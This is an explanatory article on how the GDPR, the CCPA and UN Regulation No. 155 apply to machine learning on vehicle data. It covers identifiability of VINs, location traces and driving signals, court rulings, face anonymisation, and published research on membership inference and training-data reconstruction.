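# How GDPR, CCPA and UNECE vehicle cybersecurity rules apply to machine learning on vehicle data

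## What vehicle data does a machine-learning pipeline use, and which rules apply to it?

Machine learning on vehicle data means training computer models on what cars record as people drive them. A carmaker trains a model to find pedestrians in camera images, an insurer to score how riskily a customer drives, and a supplier to detect from a cabin camera that a driver is nodding off. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, so nobody writes the rules of recognition by hand. The examples come from real cars with people in and around them.

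Much of the vehicle data used in machine learning is personal data, so privacy laws limit what companies may do with it. These laws include the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Cars must also meet technical rules before manufacturers may sell them. Many countries take these rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a body of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose UN Regulation No. 155 covers protecting vehicles from cyberattacks. Both kinds of rule affect the machine-learning pipeline, which runs from recording data in the vehicle through upload, labelling and training to installing the model in vehicles and monitoring it there.

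### The pipeline, stage by stage

A hypothetical carmaker with 100,000 cars on the road wants a better pedestrian detector, so each car uploads two ten-second clips a week from its forward camera. Each clip includes the time, the location and the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to that car. The carmaker receives 200,000 clips a week, or about 556 hours of video. At 30 frames a second, that is 60 million still images.

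The pipeline starts with the data that vehicles record. Telemetry is the engineering term for measurements that a vehicle records or sends about itself, such as speed, braking, location and faults. *On the Road to Risk*, an October 2026 analysis by the US privacy group EPIC, describes vehicles that routinely collect and transmit details of driving behaviour, location and in-car functions. *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a short checklist for companies from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), also lists biometric data. The EDPB brings together EU data protection authorities and issues common guidance on the GDPR.

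Telemetry mostly concerns the driver, but the VIN can be traced to the owner, who may be a spouse, an employer or a rental company. Cabin cameras and microphones record passengers. The forward camera in the example films pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists, including their faces and number plates. Most of them have no dealings with the carmaker, and none has seen a privacy notice or a settings menu. The EDPB checklist discusses drivers, passengers and a car's next owner, but not passers-by.

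Carmakers upload only part of what their cars record. A car driven for an hour a day can film seven hours a week, and the example car sends twenty seconds, less than a thousandth of that. Software in the car selects what to send. This is edge computing, which takes place in the vehicle, whereas cloud computing takes place on remote servers, which vehicle regulations call the back end. Typical triggers are hard braking, an uncertain detection of a person, or a standing request from the engineers for footage of, for example, children at dusk. The software has to examine the whole stream to select the twenty seconds, so it handles data about many people who never appear in an upload. The selection also skews the data the carmaker receives. A hard-braking trigger collects near misses, which are often the result of somebody's mistake. The EDPB counts speed combined with location as data that can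 reveal a traffic offence, and a clip with more than one position fix gives both.

The car uploads the clip over the mobile network to servers run by the manufacturer or a cloud company it hires. Until then, the clip is stored in the owner's car. Once data leaves the car, more parties can receive it, and the EDPB names infrastructure managers, insurers and repairers as well as manufacturers.

A careful carmaker stores the video separately from the identifiers. It replaces the VIN with a random code and keeps the table that matches codes to VINs elsewhere. The clips are then pseudonymised data, because someone can link them to a person only with the additional information in that table. The carmaker also accumulates backups, search indexes and copies for different teams. *AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria et al., 2025), an account of a privacy-engineering project for cars, points to huge data leaks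 in the industry, especially of location data.

Labelling adds information that the camera did not record. Annotators, often employees of an outside firm, draw a box around every pedestrian and attach categories such as "child" or "wheelchair user". Sometimes a second model does part of this work. Watching one week's clips once at normal speed would take fourteen people 40 hours each, not counting the time to draw boxes. By this stage, a stranger may have gone frame by frame through footage of the woman who crossed in front of the car. Labelling also produces records of the annotators' own speed and errors.

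Training uses the labelled images to set the model's parameters. The program runs the model on an image, compares the output with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the collection. The resulting file of numbers contains no playable clips, but it may still retain some information about the people who appeared in them.

Engineers then validate the model on clips they held back from training, and can also validate it in customers' cars. Pape and colleagues describe silent testing, in which a new system runs in these cars on public roads without controlling them, while a human or an existing automated system drives. The occupants take no active part in the test. Safety validation is a main use of the results, but the recordings can also be used as new training data, so validation can also be a stage of data collection.

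The carmaker sends the finished model to the cars over the air. To do this, it needs each car's VIN, its hardware and software versions, and a report of whether the update worked, so this data mostly concerns owners. The carmaker then monitors the model for as long as it runs. Cars send back reports of false alarms, missed pedestrians and moments when the driver overrode the system. These reports concern the driver and whoever was in front of the car. Engineers use them to decide which clips to request next, which restarts the pipeline.

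Other pipelines have the same stages but collect data about different people. An insurer that prices by driving style can use braking and acceleration data without video, so its data concerns almost only the driver. A drowsiness detector requires images of the driver's face and eyes, and its camera may also capture the passenger's.

### The GDPR, the CCPA and UN Regulation No. 155

The GDPR is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It replaced a 1995 directive that each state had turned into national law in its own way, which created some difficulty for companies that worked across borders (Shahlaei and Berente, 2024, *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations*). The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the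 data on a controller's behalf. It also applies to a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order the company to stop using the data, which may hurt a training programme more than the fine. Fines must be proportionate, and Shahlaei and Berente note that a company's demonstrable efforts to comply count in its favour.

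The core of the GDPR is a set of seven principles in Article 5:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: a company needs a legal ground and must tell people what it does with their data.
- Purpose limitation: it may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.
- Data minimisation: it may handle no more personal data than the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: it must correct or erase data that is wrong.
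- Storage limitation: it may not keep data in identifiable form longer than necessary.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it must keep the data secure.
- Accountability: it must be able to prove that it respects the other six.

The CCPA is a state statute of 2018, the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States. California's voters strengthened it in 2020, and the same vote created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which writes the detailed regulations and enforces the act alongside the state's Attorney General. The act protects California residents, employees and job applicants included. It binds for-profit businesses that do business in California, decide why and how to process residents' personal information and, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, meet any one of these thresholds:

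- gross revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding calendar year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning half or more of annual revenue from selling or sharing residents' personal information.

Any company that has sold 100,000 cars far exceeds the revenue threshold. A young company that trains driving models on its own footage might not meet it. That company might not meet the 100,000-resident threshold either, because that threshold covers only people whose information a company buys, sells or shares, not those whose information it merely collects.

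CCPA penalties apply per violation. The law firm Orrick (2024) gives the maximum as $2,663, or $7,988 for violations that are intentional or involve children under 16. CalPrivacy adjusts these amounts for inflation every two years, with the next adjustment due in January 2027. At the lower rate, one violation for each of 10,000 Californian owners could bring penalties of up to $26.6 million. Two recent penalties in the transport business were far lower. The vehicle rental company Hertz was fined $1.55 million (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026), and the ride-hailing company Lyft was penalized $1.8 million (California Attorney General, *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026). Both cases were about customers' ability to opt out. Unlike the General Motors settlement, neither was based on data from the vehicle itself. California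 residents can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches.

UN Regulation No. 155 was made under a 1958 treaty whose parties agree on common technical rules for vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. Countries that apply the regulation make it a condition of type approval, the official certification that a vehicle model meets the rules. *UN Regulation No. 155*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2025, covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The manufacturer must hold a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), its organisation-wide process for handling cyber risk, and must then obtain approval for each vehicle type. Suppliers cannot apply, but the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, explains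 that manufacturers have to pass security requirements down to any supplier that could introduce a risk. According to the same guidance, compliance has been mandatory in the EU since July 2022 for new vehicle types and since July 2024 for existing ones, with later dates for small production runs. A companion, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates.

National approval authorities enforce Regulation No. 155 by refusing or withdrawing type approval. The regulation contains no fines, but in a market that requires type approval, a refusal keeps the new model off sale, which for most carmakers is worse than a penalty of a few million.

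Regulation No. 155 does not apply to cars sold only in the United States, which is not a party to the 1958 treaty. Manufacturers there certify their own cars' compliance with federal safety standards. The regulation also does not change national or regional privacy law, so a carmaker cannot answer a GDPR complaint by pointing to its approval. The invented carmaker's cars in Munich fall under the GDPR and Regulation No. 155, and its cars in Los Angeles fall under the CCPA. If it pools the clips from both cities in one training set, it has to deal with all three.

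### Traceability, auditability and minimisation

Traceability is the ability to follow a training item back to the vehicle it came from and forward to every model trained on it. It depends on data lineage, the record of where each item came from, what engineers did to it and which models used it. If an owner asks the invented carmaker to delete her clips, the carmaker has to find them among more than ten million a year. Auditability means that an outsider, such as a regulator or an approval authority, can check the carmaker's account of its pipeline against evidence.

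Minimisation, a GDPR principle, means collecting, using, keeping and exposing no more personal data than the stated purpose needs. California has a similar rule in section 7002 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The agency summarises the rule as requiring the collection and use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Minimisation is hard to reconcile with traceability, because the VIN that lets the carmaker trace a clip also ties the clip to a person.

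None of the three instruments was written with machine-learning models in mind. The GDPR's right to erasure is easiest to apply when a company can find and delete a record, but a model doesn't hold a separate record for each clip. Shahlaei and Berente see a similar problem earlier in the pipeline, because the duty to tell people when, for how long and why a company processes their data suits fixed categories better than the continuous flow of data from a moving car. California has since added rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must meet by 1 January 2027. Those rules apply to significant decisions about a person, such as decisions on employment or housing, which a pedestrian detector doesn't make. Regulation No. 155 lists threats to things like servers, communication channels, updates and vehicle code. That list covers a training set mainly as vehicle data on a back-end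 server.

The EU's AI Act exempts type-approved vehicles from most of its duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the EU's vehicle-approval regulations in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendments in force since 27 July 2026, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI systems in Section B products. The Act's requirements on training data and record-keeping therefore do not directly bind the maker of a pedestrian detector. The European Commission must still take them into account when it adopts new vehicle-safety rules on AI safety components. A new Article 60a also lets member states permit road tests of such systems. Emotion recognition is on a separate list of high-risk uses, so a cabin system meant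 to read a driver's emotions may still face the Act's full duties from 2 December 2027.

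## When is vehicle data personal, and can a trained model contain personal data?

Under the GDPR, data is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable human being. If the data doesn't relate to a person, or nobody could work out which person it relates to, it is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. A carmaker with truly anonymous training clips would need no legal ground for using them and would not have to delete them on request, so companies have a strong reason to claim anonymity.

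### The test of identifiability

The fullest official account of the test is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. Footage of a pedestrian relates to her by its content. In one of the EDPB's examples of effect, a taxi company collects its cars' locations to plan better routes, but the same data shows when each driver takes a break. Calling telemetry "machine data" therefore doesn't exempt a company from the GDPR. A brake-pedal signal easily relates to a person because it records someone pressing the pedal.

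Data can identify a person without naming them if it distinguishes them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one man does both, so the combination identifies him.

Recital 26 of the GDPR limits the test for whether someone is identifiable to means "reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and available technology. The risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, for example because the law forbids identification or because it would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB reads these limits narrowly. It does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, and it warns against relying on a data holder's lack of motive to identify people. It also expects AI agents to make it easier to gather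 and combine information, so a correct assessment can become wrong later.

### The VIN and the Scania ruling

One issue before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023) was whether a VIN is personal data. A German association of parts wholesalers had sued the truck maker Scania for machine-readable repair information. Scania let independent firms look up vehicles on a website but gave them no list of VINs. The Cologne court that referred the case thought VINs were generally not personal data.

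The CJEU answered that it depends on who holds the number. A VIN identifies a vehicle, so it is not personal in itself. It becomes personal for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it to a person, and registration certificates in the EU show the VIN together with the holder's name and address. If the parts firms could make that connection, the VIN was personal data for them and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplied it, even if the manufacturer could not make the connection itself. The CJEU left the Cologne court to find out whether they could. (Scania had to hand over the VINs in either case, because EU vehicle-approval law obliges manufacturers to do so and thereby gives them a legal ground.)

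The invented carmaker can link VINs to customers directly through its warranty files and app accounts, so a VIN is personal data in its hands from the start. The CJEU left room for an exception where the vehicle doesn't belong to a natural person, as with a truck owned by a haulage company. But a company car may have only one regular driver, and the carmaker knows who she is once she logs in to its app.

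### Pseudonymised data and the SRB ruling

The CJEU's second ruling concerned the bank Banco Popular. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, placed it under resolution, a procedure used instead of ordinary insolvency. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) reports that Deloitte received 1,104 comments marked with random codes, which only the SRB could match to people. Five people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them. The SRB replied that Deloitte had received no personal data.

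In September 2025 the CJEU ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, according to the press release for its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Under the text of the judgment, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, the data is not personal for a recipient such as Deloitte only if the recipient can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. If the recipient may pass the data on to somebody who can identify people, the data is personal for that transfer and for what the new holder does with it.

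The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the CJEU judged identifiability at that moment and from the SRB's perspective. Whether Deloitte could later identify anyone from the data made no difference. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since proposed writing its own reading of the judgment into the GDPR, and that the Council of the EU rejected this approach in February 2026.

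Suppose the invented carmaker sends its pseudonymised clips to an outside labelling firm but keeps the code table. The firm probably still holds personal data, even though a quick reading of the SRB ruling suggests otherwise.

The firm follows the carmaker's instructions when it draws boxes on the clips, which makes it a processor. In a draft, the EDPB takes the view that if the clips are personal data for the carmaker, they are also personal data for its processor, since otherwise companies could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. The CJEU did not rule on this point in the SRB case. But the clips would fail the CJEU's second condition anyway, because removing the VIN hides only the owner of the recording car. The faces and number plates of people in front of the car are still visible, and an annotator may recognise a neighbour. The carmaker also has to tell people about the recipients of their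 data, regardless of what the firm can see.

The SRB ruling helps more when the recipient uses the data for its own purposes and receives less of it. A university laboratory might well hold anonymous data if it receives brake-pedal traces under random codes, decides on its own research and has no customer records. The strength of that conclusion depends on how much a trace reveals.

### How few location points identify a person?

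Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) measured how few location points it takes to single out a mobile phone user in *Unique in the Crowd*. They used fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna, so the positions were rough. The researchers drew a few points at random from one person's trace and counted how many traces in the dataset contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half.

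Uniqueness fell only slowly as the data became coarser, roughly with the one-tenth power of resolution. Data ten times coarser would still have about 80% of the original uniqueness (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

The study measured uniqueness. Linking a unique trace to a name requires knowing from another source where the person was on a few occasions. That is often easy for cars, because a colleague, a parking app or a photograph on social media can supply a time and place. Finding someone's home and workplace requires even less outside information. The EDPB gives the example of tracks that cover 24 hours each and contain no direct identifiers. One user spends every weekday night in a particular residential building and office hours in a particular commercial one, which reveals both addresses.

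Each of the invented carmaker's clips includes a time and a location. A car that uploads two clips a week under one permanent code produces four points in two weeks, and GPS locates them more precisely than the antennas in the phone data did. The phone result doesn't transfer exactly, since cars keep to roads and many start from the same suburbs, but it gives the carmaker no reason to treat the codes as anonymous.

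### Can a brake pedal identify a driver?

*Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (Miro Enev and colleagues, 2016) tested whether drivers can be told apart by how they drive. Fifteen people drove the same 2009 sedan, first through set manoeuvres in a parking lot and then around a loop of about 50 miles in Seattle traffic. The researchers recorded signals from the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a car's control units. They trained classifiers on 90% of each person's data and used the rest to test whether the classifiers could identify the driver. With data from all the sensors, the classifiers identified the driver correctly every time. With enough training data, the brake pedal signal alone gave very high accuracy.

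This result is ten years old, and newer work suggests that experiments like it can overstate the method's accuracy. If training and test data come from the same drive, a classifier may identify the driver from that day's traffic or engine temperature rather than from how the person drives. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *TEMPEST*. When they split recordings at random, which put neighbouring moments in both the training and test sets, every model they tested scored about 99%. They then rebuilt an earlier system, DriverRep, on recordings of ten drivers in a Kia Soul and matched its published accuracy of about 82%. When they tested it on separate drives and removed signals that revealed the session, accuracy fell to about 25%, compared with 10% for guessing.

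Their own model turns 60 seconds of driving into an embedding, a list of 96 numbers treated as a direction in space. Training pulls each driver's embeddings together and pushes different drivers' embeddings apart by an angular margin of 0.21 radians, about 12 degrees. To identify someone, the system finds the stored embedding closest to the new one. The engineers can add a driver by storing another embedding, without retraining the model.

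The researchers tested the model on 45 volunteer truck drivers, who each drove the same vehicle once along a fixed route for 40 to 60 minutes. They trained it on the first 80% of each drive and used it to identify the driver in the last 20%. It was right about 92% of the time, although the inputs included heart rate from a wristband, which an ordinary car doesn't record. The ten Kia drivers had made four drives each, so the researchers could hold out a whole drive for testing. Accuracy in that test ranged from 41% to 66%.

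Those figures are the right comparison for real telemetry, which is collected over many days in changing conditions. They are well above chance but far from reliable. The task was also easier because the right driver was always among the candidates, and Musgrove and colleagues leave recognizing unknown drivers as an open problem. Identifying one driver out of 100,000 from pedal signals alone seems infeasible on this evidence. But a more common question is which of two or three people in a household is driving, and the VIN has already narrowed the candidates to them.

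According to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), outsiders cannot reasonably identify the volunteers in its research dataset without a comprehensive database of drivers and their driving patterns. The paper adds that many car manufacturers collect comprehensive data about their customers. So a brake-pedal trace can be anonymous for a laboratory and personal for the carmaker that recorded it, which is consistent with the Scania and SRB rulings.

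Embeddings can still be personal data, even when they replace the raw signals. Musgrove and colleagues' system stores only the 96 numbers of the embedding, which limits the exposure of sensitive data, as they point out. But those numbers are meant to tell drivers apart, which is what the EDPB means by identification.

### Do blurred or replaced faces make street images anonymous?

A street image relates to the people in it through its content. Whether they are identifiable depends first on their faces and number plates. Official registers link plates to names. In Germany, for example, a person with a legal claim from a road accident can obtain the vehicle keeper's details. The EDPB considers information that the law lets a company obtain to be reasonably within the company's reach.

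Blurring faces is the traditional remedy, but it does not reliably prevent identification. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov, 2016) showed that neural networks trained on pixelated and blurred pictures of known people could recognise faces that human viewers could not. The attack requires a list of candidates and photographs of each, so a carmaker's employees or a town's councillors are more at risk than a random passer-by. Covering the face with a solid black box prevents the attack because it leaves no part of the face visible.

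Newer tools replace each face with an artificial one. Han-Wei Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Face Anonymization Made Simple*, did this with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, and changed the identity while keeping attributes such as expression. Preserving these matters for a pedestrian detector, which may have to detect which way somebody is looking. Håkon Hukkelås and Frank Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, compared models trained on original and anonymized images. Realistic face replacement reduced performance very little, whereas blurring or masking reduced it substantially, especially when it covered whole bodies.

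None of these methods changes the rest of the picture. *Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh et al., 2016) showed that a system could often recognise people in social media photographs from their bodies, clothes and surroundings, even with their heads obscured. In a street clip, the time and place also help identify people. A man who leaves the same front door with the same dog is identifiable even if his face has been replaced.

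At scale, even a low error rate leaves many faces visible. The invented carmaker receives 60 million still images a week. Suppose one in ten shows a legible face and the software misses 1% of those. That leaves 60,000 images a week with a legible face. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and a company must treat a mixed dataset as personal unless it handles the parts separately. Altering faces and plates is therefore better understood as a way to reduce exposure than as a way to avoid the GDPR. The GDPR also still applies to any originals the carmaker keeps.

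### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself always free of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it is not always, because information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. The parameters don't store this information as named records, but the EDPB compares them to any other encoding. If someone can extract the information with reasonable means, it is still personal data.

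Some models are not anonymous because they are designed to provide data about the people whose data trained them. The EDPB gives the example of a speech generator tuned to imitate one person's voice. A driver-recognition system that stores its drivers' embeddings seems to belong in this group too. Every other model needs its own assessment. It counts as anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

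The controller has to supply the evidence. In a 2025 presentation, the secretariat of the EDPB (2025) grouped what an authority may examine:

- the model's design, including the choice of sources, the preparation of the data, the training method and any limits on outputs;
- internal or external audits;
- resistance to attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction;
- documentation.

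No single item decides the question, and how much testing an authority may expect depends partly on who can access the model. The EDPB contrasts a model that anyone can download with one that only employees can use. A pedestrian detector falls between the two. The carmaker never publishes it but sells 100,000 copies inside cars, where a determined buyer can try to extract it from the hardware, though encryption makes this harder. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to a model as well as queries, so an assessment of only the detector's normal outputs would be incomplete.

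The 2026 draft assesses what a model has learned about a person by comparing it with the model that the same training set would produce without that person's data. If a model trained on a woman's clips reveals something about her that a model trained without them would reveal equally well, the knowledge comes from the population at large and does not count against anonymity. For example, a detector may learn that people near a school at three o'clock are often children, and this passes the test for every child. A detector that behaves measurably differently because it was trained on her clips does not automatically fail, but someone could use that difference to try to infer information about her.

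### Membership inference

Membership inference uses that signal to try to find out whether a particular item, which the attacker already has, was in the training set. The simplest version relies on the model's error, or loss, which tends to be lower on examples it trained on. Reza Shokri and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, trained imitation models on their own data, compared how these behaved on items they had and had not trained on, and used the difference to infer whether an item was in the target model's training set.

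Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, refined this into a statistical test. They trained many models with the item *x* and many without it, and recorded the loss *ℓ* on *x* in both groups. They then took the loss of the target model and calculated

Λ = p(ℓ | *x* in the training set) / p(ℓ | *x* not in the training set).

A large Λ suggests that the item was in the set. Carlini and colleagues also argued that average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks, which should be judged by how many members they find while raising very few false alarms. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 clips, ten of which were in the training set. An attack that finds half the members and wrongly flags 1% of the other clips will flag five clips correctly and about ten incorrectly, so about two thirds of the flagged clips were not in the training set.

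There is direct evidence that models that interpret street scenes can leak information about their training data. In *Segmentations-Leak*, Yang He and colleagues (2020) successfully attacked semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Their data included two public collections of driving images, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They also found defences that reduced the leak with little loss of quality. For location data, the closest result concerns models that recommend the next place to visit. In *Where Have You Been?*, Kunlin Cai and colleagues (2023) inferred whether particular data had been used to train such models, and extracted places and parts of journeys. That result should not be applied without a test to models that predict where a nearby car will move in the next few seconds, because they learn from short movements relative to the road, usually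 of unidentified vehicles.

The harm from revealing that a recording was in a model's training set depends on what the set contains. An attacker who tests a street clip must already have that clip, so he learns only that the carmaker used it. The harm is greater if a drowsiness detector's makers trained it only on drivers who had fallen asleep at the wheel, because membership in the training set then reveals a fact about a person's health or conduct.

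### Reconstruction of training data

Reconstruction goes further, because the attacker starts without the item and tries to recover it. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information*, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart (2015) used a small face-recognition model and a person's name to produce a recognisable picture of that person's face. The model had a separate output for each person, whereas a pedestrian detector has one output for all pedestrians, so the same method would at best produce a picture of a typical pedestrian. The attack suits driver-recognition models much better, because they may learn a separate class for each driver.

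Niv Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images from a network's parameters alone. Their networks were small and trained on only a few hundred images. When a model is trained on millions of clips, each clip has far less influence on the parameters, although scenes that are rare or appear many times may have more.

Attempts to extract training data have succeeded most clearly with generative models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got a language model, GPT-2, to repeat hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including names and telephone numbers (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), they obtained near-copies of training pictures from image generators, including photographs of individual people. These results are directly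 relevant to a carmaker that trains a model to generate artificial driving video, because the model outputs the same kind of material it was trained on. They are much less relevant to a detector that outputs boxes and categories. The case for calling a detector anonymous is therefore stronger, but the segmentation results show that the carmaker still has to test it. When cars train models locally, the updates they send can also leak data.

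### How California draws the line

The CCPA covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that a business could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. Because the definition includes households, telemetry from a family's only car is personal information even if nobody can tell which parent was driving. The act has no general rule on whether VINs are personal information, but the right to opt out of sales does not apply to VINs that dealers and manufacturers exchange for warranty repairs and recalls. This exemption implies that VINs can be personal information under the act.

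Driving style may also count under the CCPA, whose list of identifiers includes probabilistic ones, which identify a consumer with a certainty of "more probable than not". The Kia experiment gives mixed results by that standard, since the model was right more than half the time on three of the four held-out drives and 41% of the time on the other. It would presumably meet the standard more easily with two candidate drivers instead of ten.

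Inferences are personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to build a profile of someone's behaviour, preferences or abilities. An insurer's score for risky driving closely fits this description. California's Attorney General concluded in a 2022 opinion that consumers can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them itself.

The act excludes deidentified information, which cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or used to infer information about one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the information deidentified, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. California thus requires a contract as part of deidentification, while the EDPB accepts one only as a supplement to technical measures. The act also excludes information that a business reasonably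 believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public, an exclusion with no equivalent in the GDPR's definition. A carmaker might argue that this covers footage of a person crossing a street in public view, but the argument would not extend to biometric information collected without her knowledge, such as a faceprint taken from the footage.

California has legislated on whether AI models can contain personal information, while the EU has so far relied on an opinion. Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A video generator that reproduces a recognisable pedestrian from its training clips clearly fits that description. A pedestrian detector that returns only boxes probably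 doesn't, even if an attacker can use membership inference to deduce that a clip was in the training set, because the detector never outputs that information itself.

The Californian wording is also broader than the EDPB's test because it doesn't specify whose information the system must be able to output, whereas Opinion 28/2024 concerns the people in the training data. A drowsiness detector that reports "driver asleep" outputs personal information about whoever is at the wheel, including someone who bought the car years after training ended. Read literally, the text would therefore cover the whole system as a format in which personal information exists, even though the system may retain nothing about anyone. The legislature was probably thinking of models that repeat information from their training data, but the text isn't limited to them.

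## Who is responsible, and on what legal ground may they train on vehicle data?

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, which needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Training a model is a separate use, so before the invented carmaker trains its pedestrian detector, it has to work out which companies in its supply chain are controllers and what legal ground each of them has. The CCPA also assigns companies roles, but it doesn't require them to have a legal ground in advance.

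### Roles in the supply chain

A company's role depends on what it does with the data, regardless of the label in its contract. A GDPR processor may use the data only on the controller's instructions. The CCPA's nearest equivalents of controller and processor are the business and the service provider. A service provider works for a business under a contract that must include limits set by the act. Most other recipients of the data are third parties under the act.

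| Company | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker training the detector | Controller | Business |
| Cloud host | Processor | Service provider |
| Labelling firm | Processor | Service provider |
| Parts supplier training a model to the carmaker's order | Processor | Service provider |
| Parts supplier using the clips for its own products | Controller, sometimes jointly with the carmaker | Usually third party |
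| Insurer buying driving data | Controller | Third party |

The parts supplier's role under the GDPR is the hardest to classify. Suppose a supplier makes the forward camera and trains the camera's software on the carmaker's clips. If it also keeps the clips to develop products for other carmakers, it has chosen its own purpose, and the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. If the two companies plan the collection together because both want the results, they are joint controllers. They must then agree who handles which duties, and a person can exercise her rights against either company.

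A company can be a joint controller without seeing the data. In its 2019 *Fashion ID* ruling, the CJEU held that a web shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, though not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, if a carmaker installs a camera that uploads clips straight to the camera's supplier, the carmaker probably shares responsibility for the upload.

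Under the GDPR, an insurer that buys driving data to price its policies is a separate controller from the carmaker. The carmaker therefore needs a legal ground for sharing the data, and the insurer needs its own for using it. In California, some of the data an insurer holds about its policyholders is covered by insurance law rather than the CCPA.

### May a service provider improve its own product?

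The GDPR and the CCPA differ sharply in how they treat a labelling firm that wants to use the carmaker's clips to improve its own labelling software. Under the GDPR, the firm becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground, and the carmaker needs one for sharing the clips for this purpose.

California is more lenient. Section 7050 of the CCPA regulations lets a service provider use a client's data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, even if the contract doesn't mention this purpose, as long as it doesn't use the data to perform services for anyone else. In the regulations' example, an email marketing firm may study how one client's customers respond to emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's address list to send emails for another client.

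By analogy, the labelling firm may train its software on the carmaker's clips and sell the improved labelling to a rival, but it may not use the clips themselves in the rival's project. The analogy is weaker if the software can reproduce images of people from the clips. Such software may itself contain personal information under Assembly Bill 1008, so running it for the rival might count as using the first carmaker's data. A cautious carmaker will forbid this kind of reuse in the contract.

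### Consent to read data from the car

In the EU, a carmaker needs consent to upload a clip from the car before it needs a GDPR ground for training on it. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law best known for cookie banners, requires the user's or subscriber's consent before anyone stores information on "terminal equipment" or reads information stored there. The EDPB counts a connected car as terminal equipment, like a computer or a smartphone. The rule protects the device, so it also covers information that isn't personal. A carmaker therefore still needs consent for the upload even if it anonymises the clips afterwards.

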